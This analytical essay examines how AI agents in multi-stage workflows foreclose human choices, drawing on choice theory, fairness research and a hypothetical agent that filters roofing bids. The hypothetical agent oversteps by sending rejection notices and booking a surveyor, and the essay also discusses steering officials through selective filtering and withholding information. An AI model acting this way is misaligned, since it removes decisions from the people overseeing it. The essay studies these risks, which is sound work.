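# How AI agents foreclose later human choices in multi-stage workflows

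## Choice sets in multi-stage workflows and how an early step closes them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to decide on actions, such as reading files, filling in records or sending messages, and carries them out with software tools. Organisations often give an agent one part of a longer process and leave other parts to people. In such a multi-stage workflow, each stage starts from what the previous one produced, so an agent that acts early can determine much of what a person can still choose later, even if that person makes the final decision. When an early step removes an option that someone would otherwise have had, this is called foreclosure.

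Economists have studied for decades how to compare sets of options and how much keeping a choice open is worth. More recently, AI researchers have proposed ways to measure how much a machine's action reduces what can be achieved afterwards. Both are relevant to agents in workflows, though the economists were mostly thinking about consumers and citizens.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, describes delegated work as a sequence in which a requester states what should happen, the agent acts on the requester's behalf, and a check compares the result with the request. In some assignments, other people must still assess, approve or add to what the agent delivers. These are the assignments where foreclosure arises, and the check can easily miss it. An agent told to prepare a shortlist may deliver a good one and, in doing so, close off options that nobody thought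 to mention in the request.

### Forty bids for a school roof

In a hypothetical case, a city needs to repair a school roof, and 40 contractors send in bids. A city official will choose one of them on Friday. Before then, an AI agent drops 28 bids, ranks the other 12 and writes a paragraph about each. It then emails rejection notices to the 28 contractors and books a surveyor to check the school for the roofing method in its top-ranked bid. On Thursday afternoon, the official opens a file containing the 12 paragraphs.

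The agent's handling of the bids is one stage and the official's decision is another. The agent is the upstream agent, and the official is the downstream chooser, a role that a second AI agent could also fill. The twelve bids in the file are the handed-on set. Dropping bids is a filter. The notices and the booking are triggers, which are actions that cause other people or systems to act.

The handed-on set may differ from the official's choice set, meaning the options the official can actually take at that moment. It is too small if the official remembers a bid from a firm the city has used before and still has time to ask for it. It is too large if the agent found that one of the twelve contractors has no insurance but left this out of the paragraph. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a paper on handoffs between AI agents, describes this second failure. A downstream agent often works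 from documents like the official's file, without the full upstream context, and a finding that should restrict its next step can weaken or disappear as it is passed along. This makes an unavailable option look open, whereas foreclosure removes an option the official would otherwise have had.

### Four conditions for an open option

An option is open to a chooser at a given time if it is feasible, meaning it would happen if chosen, and if the chooser knows about it, has enough time left to examine and adopt it, and has the authority to choose it. The choice set consists of all the options open to the chooser at that time.

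Write $S(a)$ for the choice set that the downstream chooser has at the moment of decision if the upstream agent takes action $a$, and $S(b)$ for the choice set under a baseline $b$, the comparison case. The options that $a$ forecloses are then

$$S(b) \setminus S(a),$$

that is, everything the chooser would have had under the baseline and does not have after $a$. The options that $a$ opens up are $S(a) \setminus S(b)$.

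An early step can defeat any of the conditions on its own. A contractor who gets a rejection notice may take another job the same afternoon, and then the bid is no longer feasible. Knowledge fails when a bid never reaches the file. It also fails, less visibly, when a paragraph about a bid leaves out the contractor's offer to spread the work over two summers, so the official doesn't learn of that option. Time can run out even when every bid is still available. The 28 bids may sit in an archive folder as long PDF files, and an official with one afternoon cannot do much with them. People tend to forget authority. Suppose the city's rules let the official choose freely among live bids but require a committee to reopen a rejected one. Sending the notice then moves the decision on all 28 bids from the official to the committee, though the contractors may still be willing and the official may still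 know about every bid.

How much the official lost depends on the baseline. If the agent had done nothing, the official would have had 40 unread bids and a list of names on Thursday afternoon. At twenty minutes a bid, the official could have read any twelve of them in four hours, but not all 40. Against that baseline, the agent foreclosed 28 particular bids but left the official able to consider as many as before, probably with more care. The loss is much clearer against a baseline in which the agent summarises all 40 bids and sends no notices. Neither baseline is correct in general, so anyone who accuses an agent of foreclosure, or clears it, should state which one they used.

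### Persuasion, error and other neighbours

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), a survey of how economists measure freedom of choice, uses an example that helps separate foreclosure from persuasion. Jill, a new graduate, has "chosen" to be a teacher. In one version, her society had already ruled out most occupations for her, including civil engineering, which she preferred. Foster calls this agenda manipulation. In another version, a village chieftain pressured her to adopt his preferences (preference manipulation), and in another, a government functionary chose for her (choice manipulation).

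Foreclosure resembles striking occupations off Jill's list, except that it requires no intention to manipulate. It differs from persuasion, which acts on what the chooser wants. If the agent's summary includes a glowing paragraph about its favourite bid but leaves the other eleven open, the agent has persuaded the official, or tried to. If the summary leaves out the two-summer offer, the agent has taken an option away. The extreme case of foreclosure is an agent that signs a contract itself, which closes every other bid at once.

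Foreclosing a choice is different from making an error. If an agent misreads a price and ranks a good bid ninth, the official can still open the bid and correct the ranking. If the agent sends out 28 rejection notices, it forecloses those 28 bids even if it applied every criterion correctly.

An agent also forecloses nothing when it carries out a limit that the chooser asked for. If the official said "drop every bid above the approved budget", the official closed those options, and the instruction belongs in the baseline. Many real instructions are vaguer. "Drop the weak ones" leaves the agent to decide what "weak" means, so the agent forecloses any options that it removes because of its interpretation.

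Foreclosure is much narrower than a general loss of human power, because it means that one action removed particular options from a particular chooser. A human clerk could foreclose bids just as the agent does. If a city's staff gradually forget how to judge a roofing bid, the city has lost something serious, but no single action took an option from anyone. Measures of how many different goals people can still reach are better suited to that kind of loss.

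### Hard cases

One of the 28 bids costs three times as much as the others and offers nothing extra, so no official would pick it. But it was open until the notice closed it, which means that the agent has foreclosed it under the definition. Whether this is a loss is an old dispute. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) describes standard consumer theory as valuing a set of options by the one the person picks. On this view, someone who loses every option except their favourite is as well off as before.

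Sen thought this was wrong and gave the example of fasting. A person who fasts and a person who starves for lack of food eat the same amount, but only the first has turned food down. Without available food, fasting is impossible, which is a real loss even to a person who was never going to eat. Sen writes $x/S$ for choosing $x$ from the set $S$. If $S$ shrinks to $T$, the person may still end up with $x$, but $x/T$ differs from $x/S$. Similarly, an auditor would see a difference between the official approving a contractor over 39 rivals and approving the only contractor presented.

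Sen also insists on separating how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom matters to their well-being. That seems the right way to handle the absurd bid, which the agent foreclosed with almost no loss.

A bid is harder to classify when the official can recover it only with extra time or work. If a rejected contractor is happy to return but the city needs three days to reissue the paperwork, the bid is closed for a decision due on Friday. If the decision were due a month later, the same rejection notice would leave the bid open, though recovering it would take some tedious work. Whether an act forecloses a choice therefore depends on the chooser's time and means as well as on the act, so it makes sense to record the extra time and resources needed alongside the verdict of open or closed. Reversibility concerns who can restore the earlier state and what they would need to do so.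 A formal right to call back any bid is not enough to keep it open. Sen quotes the economist Frank Knight as making a similar point, that the freedom to do something is empty for a person who lacks the means to do it.

The hardest case comes from government, where ministries ask the public about a planned law and may receive tens of thousands of free-text replies. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built a tool called Consult to sort them. An early version, which DSIT described in May 2025, prompted a language model in steps to label each reply as for or against the proposal, draw up topics from batches of replies, merge these into a much smaller master list, reword the topics in neutral language, and assign each reply to topics on the list. The department said the tool makes no decisions. Officials later used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review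 of the water sector, and it grouped free-text replies into themes in about two hours. Horton (2025) notes in *Government-Built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that this review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. By July 2026, demand from government teams exceeded the tool's capacity, and the sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), gives 2027 for a full rollout.

In the blog post *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, argues that a summary like this does foreclose later choices, because earlier decisions fix the scope of the final one. Picking out the most important themes in a reply is a value judgement that loses information, and several different summaries can all be correct. Different themes may lead to a different story about what the public wants, and then to a different range of policies that look reasonable.

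Of the four conditions, the summary can undermine knowledge and the time to recover it. Feasibility and authority are untouched, because Parliament can still pass whatever law it likes. If 40 of the 50,000 replies propose a scheme that nobody in the department had thought of, and the merging step folds them into "concerns about cost", the minister never hears of the scheme and the summary has foreclosed it. If the summary only makes a familiar policy look less popular than it is, it misleads the minister but leaves the option open. So benjosaur is right about some summaries, and the merging step is where to check for foreclosure.

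That step involves a lot of discretion. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI using four methods, including a script that sent every document to a language model and returned 57 overlapping themes. Two further passes cut these to nine, using criteria the researchers set themselves. They conclude in Leam (2026), *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, that whoever writes the merging criteria decides which themes exist. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 language models summarised 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that they systematically under-represented minority views. Newer models may do better. A report on a similar tool at Britain's transport department, covered by Computer Weekly, warns that a model may do worse on replies in poor English or slang.

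Some evidence is reassuring, however. According to DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, officials will not read every response on major consultations, but they will always review the themes and how the tool sorts replies into them. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that in a trial on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections made a negligible difference to the overall ranking of themes. This is good evidence about common themes but weak evidence about the scheme with 40 supporters, which could disappear without changing the ranking.

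Human readers also miss things, so the tool should be compared with them. In DSIT's own test, two policy advisers who labelled the same replies agreed with each other on themes only 62% of the time. The tool matched a senior adviser's labels 62% of the time, while the two advisers matched them 70 to 73% of the time. benjosaur accepts in a footnote that a different outcome doesn't prove that humans lost agency, since different people would also have reached different outcomes. benjosaur would instead compare the whole spread of outcomes with AI to the spread without it. On that view, the tool forecloses a policy option if human teams would usually have brought it to the minister's attention and the tool usually does not.

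A filter can also discard a large amount of material without foreclosing any later choice. The UK health department classified 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as fraudulent output from bots and excluded them from its analysis. Almost all of the excluded responses opposed restrictions on vapes (Bowthorpe, 2026, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*). If the department classified them correctly, none of these roughly 90,000 responses expressed a real person's view, and keeping them would have made it harder to find out what people had actually proposed.

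### Comparing one choice set with another

Finally, suppose the agent rejects one bid and then writes to two other contractors, who each send a new offer. It has foreclosed one option and opened two. The new offers do not cancel the loss, because the official may have wanted the rejected bid. Judging whether the official is better off overall requires comparing the whole set of options before the agent acted with the whole set afterward.

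The obvious method is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed what one must believe in order to count. Take a finite collection of options, and write $A \succeq B$ for "set $A$ offers at least as much freedom of choice as set $B$". The relation is reflexive and transitive (if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$). Write $\sim$ for a tie and $\succ$ for strictly more freedom. There are three axioms:

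- Anonymity: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for any two options. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
- Strict monotonicity: $\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$ for distinct options. Having two options is better than having one of them alone.
- Independence: if $c$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succeq B$ exactly when $A \cup \{c\} \succeq B \cup \{c\}$. Adding the same option to both sets, or taking it from both, leaves the comparison as it was.

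The only ranking that satisfies all three orders sets by size, with $A \succeq B$ exactly when $|A| \geq |B|$. Anonymity gives $\{a\} \sim \{c\}$, and adding $b$ to both sides gives $\{a, b\} \sim \{b, c\}$. Likewise $\{b\} \sim \{d\}$, and adding $c$ gives $\{b, c\} \sim \{c, d\}$. By transitivity $\{a, b\} \sim \{c, d\}$, so any two disjoint pairs tie, and the same argument works for sets of any size. Independence also extends strict monotonicity, so every set ranks strictly above its proper subsets. If $A$ is larger than $B$, then some proper subset $C$ of $A$ is the same size as $B$. Then $A \succ C$ and $C \sim B$, so $A \succ B$.

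Pattanaik and Xu called the counting principle "naive", and their theorem can be read as a reason to doubt one of its axioms. Foster traces the problem to anonymity, which treats the choice between one excellent bid and nothing as equal to the choice between one terrible bid and nothing. Weakening strict monotonicity and independence still leaves only rankings based on number. If strict monotonicity is replaced with the milder claim that an extra option never reduces freedom, the only ranking allowed besides counting is the trivial one on which all sets tie. If we also keep only the half of independence that concerns adding options, the remaining rankings all count options up to some number $k$ and ignore any beyond it. Such a cap can be reasonable, for example a cap of twelve for an official who has time to read only twelve bids.

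If the official's order of preference is known, one can fix this by ranking sets by their best member, though that ignores how many options are left. Under this ranking, an agent that hands on the official's favourite bid and destroys the other 39 does no harm, which is the view Sen attacked. Foster sets out several compromises that use both a set's size, $c$, and $u$, the number of options in the full collection that its best member beats or ties. Suppose the agent could hand on either 12 bids including the official's favourite ($u = 40$, $c = 12$) or 20 bids without the official's top three ($u = 37$, $c = 20$).

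| Rule | Which handed-on set ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Count the options | The 20 bids |
| Compare the best option | The 12 bids |
| Best option first, number to break ties | The 12 bids |
| Number first, best option to break ties | The 20 bids |
| Average of $u$ and $c$ | The 20 bids (28.5 against 26) |
| Rank only if quality and number agree | No verdict |

The answer depends on which rule is chosen, and the mathematics does not determine that choice. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion of supplementing freedom of choice with preferences, and proves that the combined ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences already favour whichever set offers more freedom. Without that condition, strict comparisons are still transitive, but ties may not be.

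A count of options also doesn't measure how much they differ. By count, twelve near-identical offers of a felt roof beat five offers that include felt, slate, metal and a phased repair. Foster mentions a proposal by Klemisch-Ahlert to look at the characteristics of the options, or how much they differ, instead of their number. That would fix the roofing example, but someone would have to decide which differences matter. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, takes the worry further and argues that people can face abundant options and still have little real choice. Ji writes about careers and welfare claims, where an AI system turns merit into a score or need into a predicted cost before anyone makes a final decision. If the agent has already reduced "good roof" to price, all twelve bids may reflect the same idea of a good roof.

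The defence of counting options that Foster describes applies only when we know nothing about them except that they differ, so we can't fault the count for ignoring their quality. An agent that has read 40 bids knows a great deal about them. If its developers scored it on how many options it passes on, it could also raise its score by including weak ones.

The agent usually doesn't know what the official will want on Friday. Foster describes a ranking for this, called effective freedom, which uses a list of every order of preference the chooser might turn out to have. Set $A$ offers at least as much freedom as set $B$ if, under each order on the list, the best option in $A$ is at least as good as the best in $B$. If the list has only one order, this is the same as the best-option rule. If it has every conceivable order, $A$ ranks at least as high as $B$ only if $A$ contains all of $B$. Between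 these extremes, the ranking favours variety. If the official might care most about price, noise during lessons or the length of the guarantee, then three bids, each the best on one of these, offer as much freedom as all 40, and twelve cheap, noisy ones offer less.

This rule suits an upstream agent better than the others, but it leaves many pairs of sets unranked and depends on the list of preference orders being right. An agent that hasn't considered that the official might care about noise will drop the quiet bid and record no loss. The rule also doesn't answer Sen's objection. If one bid is best under every order on the list, the rule lets the agent hand over only that bid, leaving the official no other bid to reject.

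## Filtering and shortlisting: when removing options changes the final choice

When the agent cuts 40 bids to 12, whether the official hires a different contractor depends on how the official chooses. Removing just two bids can change the outcome, though removing 28 may not. Economists describe how someone chooses with a choice function, a rule $C$ that takes any menu of options $A$ and returns the chosen ones, so $C(A)$ is always part of $A$. If the official always hires the cheapest contractor, $C(A)$ is the lowest bid in $A$. A choice function can also return several options, so the agent's filter is one too.

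### Path independence

Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied choice functions whose result does not depend on how someone divides up the menu along the way. Put the options into two piles, $A$ and $B$, choose from each pile, and then choose again among the winners. The function is path-independent if this always gives the same result as choosing from everything at once:

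$$C(A \cup B) = C(C(A) \cup C(B)).$$

Hiring the lowest bidder passes this test. The cheapest of the 40 bids is also the cheapest in its pile, so it reaches the second round and wins there too.

Lahiri notes in *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting* that path independence is equivalent to two simpler conditions together. One is Chernoff's condition, also known as heritage, which requires that $C(B) \cap A \subseteq C(A)$ whenever $A \subseteq B$. If the official would pick an option from a large menu, the official must also pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. Under this condition, a bid that would have beaten 39 rivals cannot lose because the agent filtered some of them out.

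The other is the outcast condition, which says that if $C(A) \subseteq B \subseteq A$, then $C(B) = C(A)$. Removing options that the official was not going to pick does not change the choice. Aizerman's condition, as stated in *Choice functions over a finite set* (1985), requires only $C(B) \subseteq C(A)$ in the same case, so removing unchosen options cannot cause another unchosen option to be chosen. Chernoff's condition gives the opposite inclusion, $C(A) \subseteq C(B)$, which is why it is paired with Aizerman's condition in some papers and with outcast in others.

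Chernoff's condition and the outcast condition together imply path independence. By Chernoff's condition, every option in $C(A \cup B)$ is also chosen from whichever of $A$ or $B$ contains it, so $C(A) \cup C(B)$ contains all of $C(A \cup B)$. Narrowing $A \cup B$ to $C(A) \cup C(B)$ therefore removes only unchosen options. By the outcast condition, this doesn't change the choice, so $C(C(A) \cup C(B)) = C(A \cup B)$. *Stable sets of contracts in two-sided markets* (2021) derives the two conditions from path independence in a similar number of steps.

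If the official picks exactly one option from every menu, the two conditions are equivalent. They can differ when a stage can pass several options to the next. Suppose the official strikes out every bid that a surveyor has judged worse than another bid in the file. The surveyor has ranked the felt roof above the metal one and the metal one above the slate one, but has never compared felt with slate. With all three bids in the file, only felt remains. If the agent first drops the metal bid because the official would have struck it out anyway, both felt and slate remain. Chernoff's condition holds here but the outcast condition fails, and the school may get a slate roof that the official would have ruled out if the agent had kept the metal bid.

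Chernoff's condition fails when options complement each other. *A short way to stability* (2025) calls the condition substitutability, meaning that if one selected item becomes unavailable, the others remain part of the choice. Suppose the official would hire a roofer and a separate scaffolding firm because together they cost less than a contractor who does everything. An agent that judges bids one at a time may drop the scaffolding firm because it did not offer to repair the roof. The roofer's bid remains, but the official can't use it without scaffolding and hires the contractor who does everything.

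### When a shortlist loses nothing

Let $F(A)$ denote the shortlist the official receives from the full menu $A$. The official makes the same choice from both, $C(F(A)) = C(A)$, if the official's pick from the full menu survives the filter, $C(A) \subseteq F(A)$, and the official's way of choosing satisfies the outcast condition, meaning that dropping unchosen options does not change the pick. Checking only whether the good bids made the shortlist therefore misses some changed decisions.

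Suppose an official receives five bids of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand. The official distrusts low bids, which tend to grow once work has begun, but also doesn't want to overpay, so picks the median, 30. If the agent first drops 10 and 20 as too low to be credible, the official picks 40, even though 30 is still available. This rule also violates path independence, which requires that splitting the options into groups for a first round not change the final choice. If the bids are split into {10, 20, 30} and {30, 40, 50}, the official picks 20 from the first group and 40 from the second, so 30 never reaches the second round.

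Which bids the agent removes matters more here than how many. Removing 10 and 50 leaves the official's pick at 30, while removing 40 and 50 moves it to 20. An agent that knew the official's rule could therefore steer the result without hiding the preferred bid, which is a form of agenda control.

The official can reasonably use the other prices as evidence of what the job ought to cost, instead of simply ranking the bids and taking the best. When the agent removed bids, it removed that evidence too. The agent can easily fix this by reporting the median of all the prices it received. It can then drop any bids except the 30 bid without doing harm, because the official can rank those left by how close they are to 30. A figure like this would not help the roofer who needed a scaffolding firm.

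The agent's own filter can fail the same test. Forty bids may be too much to read at once, so the agent might split them into four batches of ten and keep the best three from each. Even if it ranks every bid perfectly, it can drop the fourth-best bid in a strong batch and keep a worse one from a weak batch, so the shortlist depends on the order of the files in the folder. *Sequential choice functions and stability problems* (2024) points out that taking the best $q$ options by one fixed ranking is path-independent. However, the agent must use the same $q$ in both rounds. For a final shortlist of twelve, it must keep up to twelve bids from each batch, so with batches of ten it cannot drop any bids until it merges the batches.

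### Several filters in a row

Now suppose the bids go through three filters before they reach the official. One agent checks the paperwork, another checks the technical plan, and a third cuts the list to twelve. Each keeps the official's preferred bid with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. The bid gets through all three with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729,$$

so the official loses it more than a quarter of the time. Whoever runs one of these filters sees an error rate of 10%, which may look acceptable. To keep the bid 90% of the time overall, each filter would need to keep it about 96.5% of the time.

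An official with 40 unread bids might miss the best one even more often, so the 0.729 does not directly measure harm. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyses an algorithm that passes $k$ of $n$ items to a person, who then picks one. Both have only noisy information about which item is best. Under several models of the noise, the chance of ending with the best item is highest when $1 < k < n$, even if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate. A filter that sometimes drops the best bid can therefore still make the official more likely to choose it. Some trials have also found that narrowing a menu helps.

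When filters run in a chain, correlated errors make the preferred bid more likely to survive. If all three filters would drop exactly the same bids, the second and third remove nothing more, and the preferred bid survives with probability 0.9. The usual concern about correlation applies instead when several agents each review every bid and a bid goes forward if any of them keeps it.

| Probability that the preferred bid survives | Independent errors | Identical errors | Errors that never coincide |
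|---|---|---|---|
| It must pass all three filters | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| It must pass at least one of three | 0.999 | 0.9 | 1 |

When agents make correlated errors, a second agent usually won't recover the options that the first wrongly removed. The losses also fall repeatedly on the same contractors. If errors are independent, a contractor whom one city's agent wrongly drops has a fair chance in the next city, but if errors are identical, that contractor loses everywhere.

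Language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even ones with different designs. The paper also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

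Some of that 20% were surely a poor fit for the job, and models that agree about weak candidates are not making an error. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, make more progress on this problem. They gave ten open models a job vacancy and two applicants and asked which applicant to interview. They tested both the base version of each model and the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions and give better answers. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that applicant less than half the time. Exclusion rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the further-trained ones.

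Most of the rise came from agreement unrelated to demographic bias, probably agreement on merit, since the further-trained models gave more weight to how well applicants matched the job. But when Bone and colleagues varied only the name and graduation year on otherwise identical profiles, the further-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones, which is a shared error. The models were fairly small and were given lists of traits instead of full résumés, so the exact figures may not apply to employers' systems. Still, a city that has a second agent recheck rejected bids should not expect the 0.99 survival rate that two independent filters, each right 90% of the time, would give.

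### Fair stages and unfair pipelines

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have studied the same kind of process from the perspective of the people it filters. They ask whether a process is fair to applicants overall if each of its stages is fair. The answer also matters to the official, who cannot choose good bids from small firms if a filter regularly drops them.

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, start from equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people in two groups have the same chance of selection. They loosen this so that a stage may favour one group by a set factor, for instance to correct a known bias. Suppose the interview stage passes qualified minority applicants at $1 + \varepsilon$ times the rate of qualified majority applicants, and the hiring stage then picks them at $1 + \delta$ times the rate. A person's chance of getting the job is the chance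 of an interview times the chance of being hired after one, so the advantages multiply, and the factor for the whole process is

$$(1 + \varepsilon)(1 + \delta).$$

Disadvantages multiply in the same way. If an agent shortlists good bids from small roofing firms at 80% of the rate for large firms, and the official then picks the shortlisted small firms at 80% of the rate for large ones, a good small firm is 64% as likely to win as a good large firm.

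In one example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs, with the same share of each group qualified. Tripling the odds of minority applicants at either stage raises their expected number of hires from 0.2 to 0.5. If one stage triples their odds and the other cuts them to a third, the expected number stays at 0.2.

The multiplication rests on three assumptions: nobody gets the job without passing the first stage, the second stage has its stated factor among qualified people who reached it, and the first stage has its stated factor among people qualified for the job rather than people who look qualified for an interview. Bower and colleagues call the last assumption "a bit troublesome", and it is the one most likely to fail when different people run the stages. Someone may be excellent at the work but have a poor résumé because nobody showed them how to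 write one. An agent could likewise treat well-written bids from small and large firms exactly alike and still lose many good small roofers who write bad bids. The official can't always make up for this, because if only one bid from a small firm reaches the file, the most the official can do is pick that one.

Recommendation systems have the same weakness at a larger scale. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes how a job site first cuts millions of items to hundreds or thousands, then scores those with more careful models. A separate engineering team may run the first step and tune it to a single outcome such as clicks, though the user wants a job. The later models, however fair, can't recommend a vacancy that the first step did not retrieve. Hsu and colleagues propose judging the first step by the expected quality of the best item it passes on, which is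 close to the economists' rule of ranking a menu by its best member.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, prove that two stages that are each fair can be arbitrarily unfair together. They use individual fairness, which compares people instead of groups. A distance $D(u, v)$ between 0 and 1 measures how much two people differ in what matters for the task, and a process is fair if no two people's chances differ by more than the distance between them. For example, a company might divide all its applicants into teams and hire one team at random. This stage is fair because everyone has the same chance of being hired. A manager then promotes everyone hired if they are from one particular team, and nobody otherwise. This stage is also fair, because the manager treats all the members of the hired team alike. Checking each stage separately would therefore not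 reveal that a person on the favoured team is certain of promotion once hired, while an equally good person on another team has no chance of it.

The same thing happens with less contrived rules. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Frank are equally qualified, and each team promotes one person on average. Alice has a 35% chance of promotion because her team includes an equally strong colleague, while Frank has a 57% chance because his teammates are weaker. A company that puts talented minority hires on the same team so they can support each other will therefore reduce their chances of promotion. Spreading them across teams solves this, but if everyone on a team gets the same bonus, based on the team's average performance, these hires lose money by being on weaker teams. Whether the grouping is harmful depends on a rule that someone applies later. Similarly, a roofing bid's chances depend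 on which eleven other bids are in its file.

One answer would be to design both stages as a unit. Dwork and colleagues consider this highly impractical, since employers change their pay rules as the market changes, and a manager who sets bonuses may not even know that software screened the résumés. They instead design the first stage to be fair in combination with every later rule in a permitted family $\mathcal{F}$. The designer does not need a list of these rules, only a bound on how differently any of them could treat person $u$ on team $C_1$ and person $v$ on team $C_2$:

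$$\delta\big((C_1, u), (C_2, v)\big) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} |f(C_1, u) - f(C_2, v)|,$$

where $f(C, u)$ is the score that rule $f$ gives to $u$ on team $C$. An overestimate of $\delta$ is also safe, though it restricts the first stage more. The designer then groups together the situations that all permitted rules treat alike, and gives similar people similar chances of landing in each group.

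They design a fair first stage for two kinds of later rule. Under the first kind, someone who replaces a similar team member fares about as well as that member did. The first stage can then give similar applicants similar weights and keep each applicant with a probability set by their weight. If enough people remain, it draws the team from them at random; otherwise it starts again. The second kind of rule depends only on how many people of each quality level are on the team. The first stage then decides how many to take from each level and may use any fair method to choose within a level, so a company can still require, say, a mix of engineers and designers. A manager may later switch between any rules in the permitted family without making the process unfair, but for some families no first stage can guarantee this.

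These methods protect the bidders, whose interests can conflict with the official's. A strict cut after the twelfth bid violates individual fairness, because bids twelve and thirteen may be almost identical, yet the official is certain to see one and not the other. The remedy is a lottery near the cut-off, but it may drop the bid the official would have chosen. A city could accept this limit on the official's choice for the sake of fair treatment.

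### What the agent has to know about the official

An agent rarely knows the official's choice function exactly, but it usually knows something about it.

*Stable and metastable contract networks* (2022) restates a theorem by Aizerman and Malishevski that every path-independent filter that always returns something works like a list of rankings. The filter takes the top option under each ranking and pools the results. An agent can therefore build its filter from the same list of possible preferences that effective freedom uses, and the official's favourite survives if the official's actual ranking is on that list.

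An agent can make a shortlist too short even when it considers every criterion. Suppose one bid scores 10 out of 10 on price and 2 on the guarantee, another scores 2 and 10, and a third scores 8 on both. An agent that keeps only the best bid on each criterion drops the third. An official who weighs the two criteria equally would have picked that bid, because its scores add up to 16 and each of the others' add up to 12.

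A safer filter drops a bid only if another bid is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule is also path-independent, and the agent only needs to know what the criteria are and which direction is better on each, not how the official weighs them. It works for any official who would always take an improvement on one criterion if nothing else got worse. That excludes the official who takes the median price, so the agent still has to find out whether the official judges bids on their own merits or against each other.

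This safety makes the file longer. If 40 bids had random and independent scores, on average about 4 would survive with two criteria, 10 with three, 17 with four and 24 with five. Among real bids, higher quality tends to come at a higher price, so more would survive. With three criteria, the file is about as long as the agent's shortlist of twelve. But an official who cares about five criteria has to tell the agent something about their relative importance, read about 24 bids, or accept that the favourite may be missing.

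Past decisions can substitute for some of this knowledge. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) describes a method that works with any scoring system. It uses past cases in which people recorded who turned out to be qualified, and sets the cut-off so that shortlists contain a required number of qualified candidates on average. The shortlists are also nearly as short as the given scores allow while meeting that requirement. A city that has bought hundreds of roofs might have enough records to use the method, as long as the people who kept them meant the same thing by "qualified" as the current official does.

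But the guarantee covers the average over many pools of bids, and Wang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible in general for each pool, even if the scores are right on average. Suppose the official wants four good bids out of 40, and some kinds of bid are always good while others are good one time in ten. If the whole pool is of the first kind, a shortlist of four is enough, but if it is of the second, the shortlist needs all 40. An agent that scores both kinds the same will make the shortlist the same length for either pool, so for one of them it will be at least 18 bids too long or too short.

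## Ranking, summaries and how much discretion the final human has

Suppose the official's preferred bid passed the agent's filter and is among the twelve in the file. The agent has also ranked the twelve and written a paragraph about each, and the official may read little else before Friday. The city's rules give the official a formal right to pick any of them, but discretion is the real ability to decide differently, and the official may have much less of it than the rules suggest.

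### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss holds formal authority, and a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one. Here, the official corresponds to the boss and the AI agent to the subordinate.

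At least one project is so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. With probability $E$ the official finds out what every project is worth, and with probability $e$ the agent does. An informed official picks the best project, worth $B$. If only the agent is informed, it recommends the project it likes best, which is worth $\alpha B$ to the official on average. The number $\alpha$, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests match. The official accepts the recommendation, because $\alpha B$ is better than nothing and any other pick would be a gamble. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The official's expected payoff is therefore

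$$EB + (1 - E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E),$$

where $g(E)$ is the cost of the official's own research.

If $E = 0.2$ and $e = 0.9$, the official really decides in 20% of cases. In another 72%, the agent's recommendation goes through, though the official could have overruled it. Approving it is sensible for someone who knows so little about the bids, so telling the official to be more critical won't help much unless they also learn more.

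Overload and urgency both lower $E$. Aghion and Tirole also point out that a boss who waits for the subordinate's report may then have no time to investigate. Their examples are company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to approve whatever arrives. The official who first opens the file on Thursday afternoon is in the same position.

A subordinate may also prefer to keep the boss uninformed. Let $b$ be what the subordinate gains from its own favourite project, $\beta b$ what it gains on average from the boss's favourite, and $e$ the probability that the subordinate is informed. The subordinate benefits from a better-informed boss only if $\beta > e$. If it is likely to be informed and its interests differ a lot from the boss's, it does better by saying little. An AI agent may have no such motive, but a company that sells both roofing materials and the agent might.

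If the agent can supply easily verified evidence, the official can use formal authority without reading everything. The official can refuse to approve any bid until the agent has ruled out the harmful ones, for instance by attaching each contractor's insurance certificate. Aghion and Tirole mention this in a footnote, but it may be the most practical idea in the paper.

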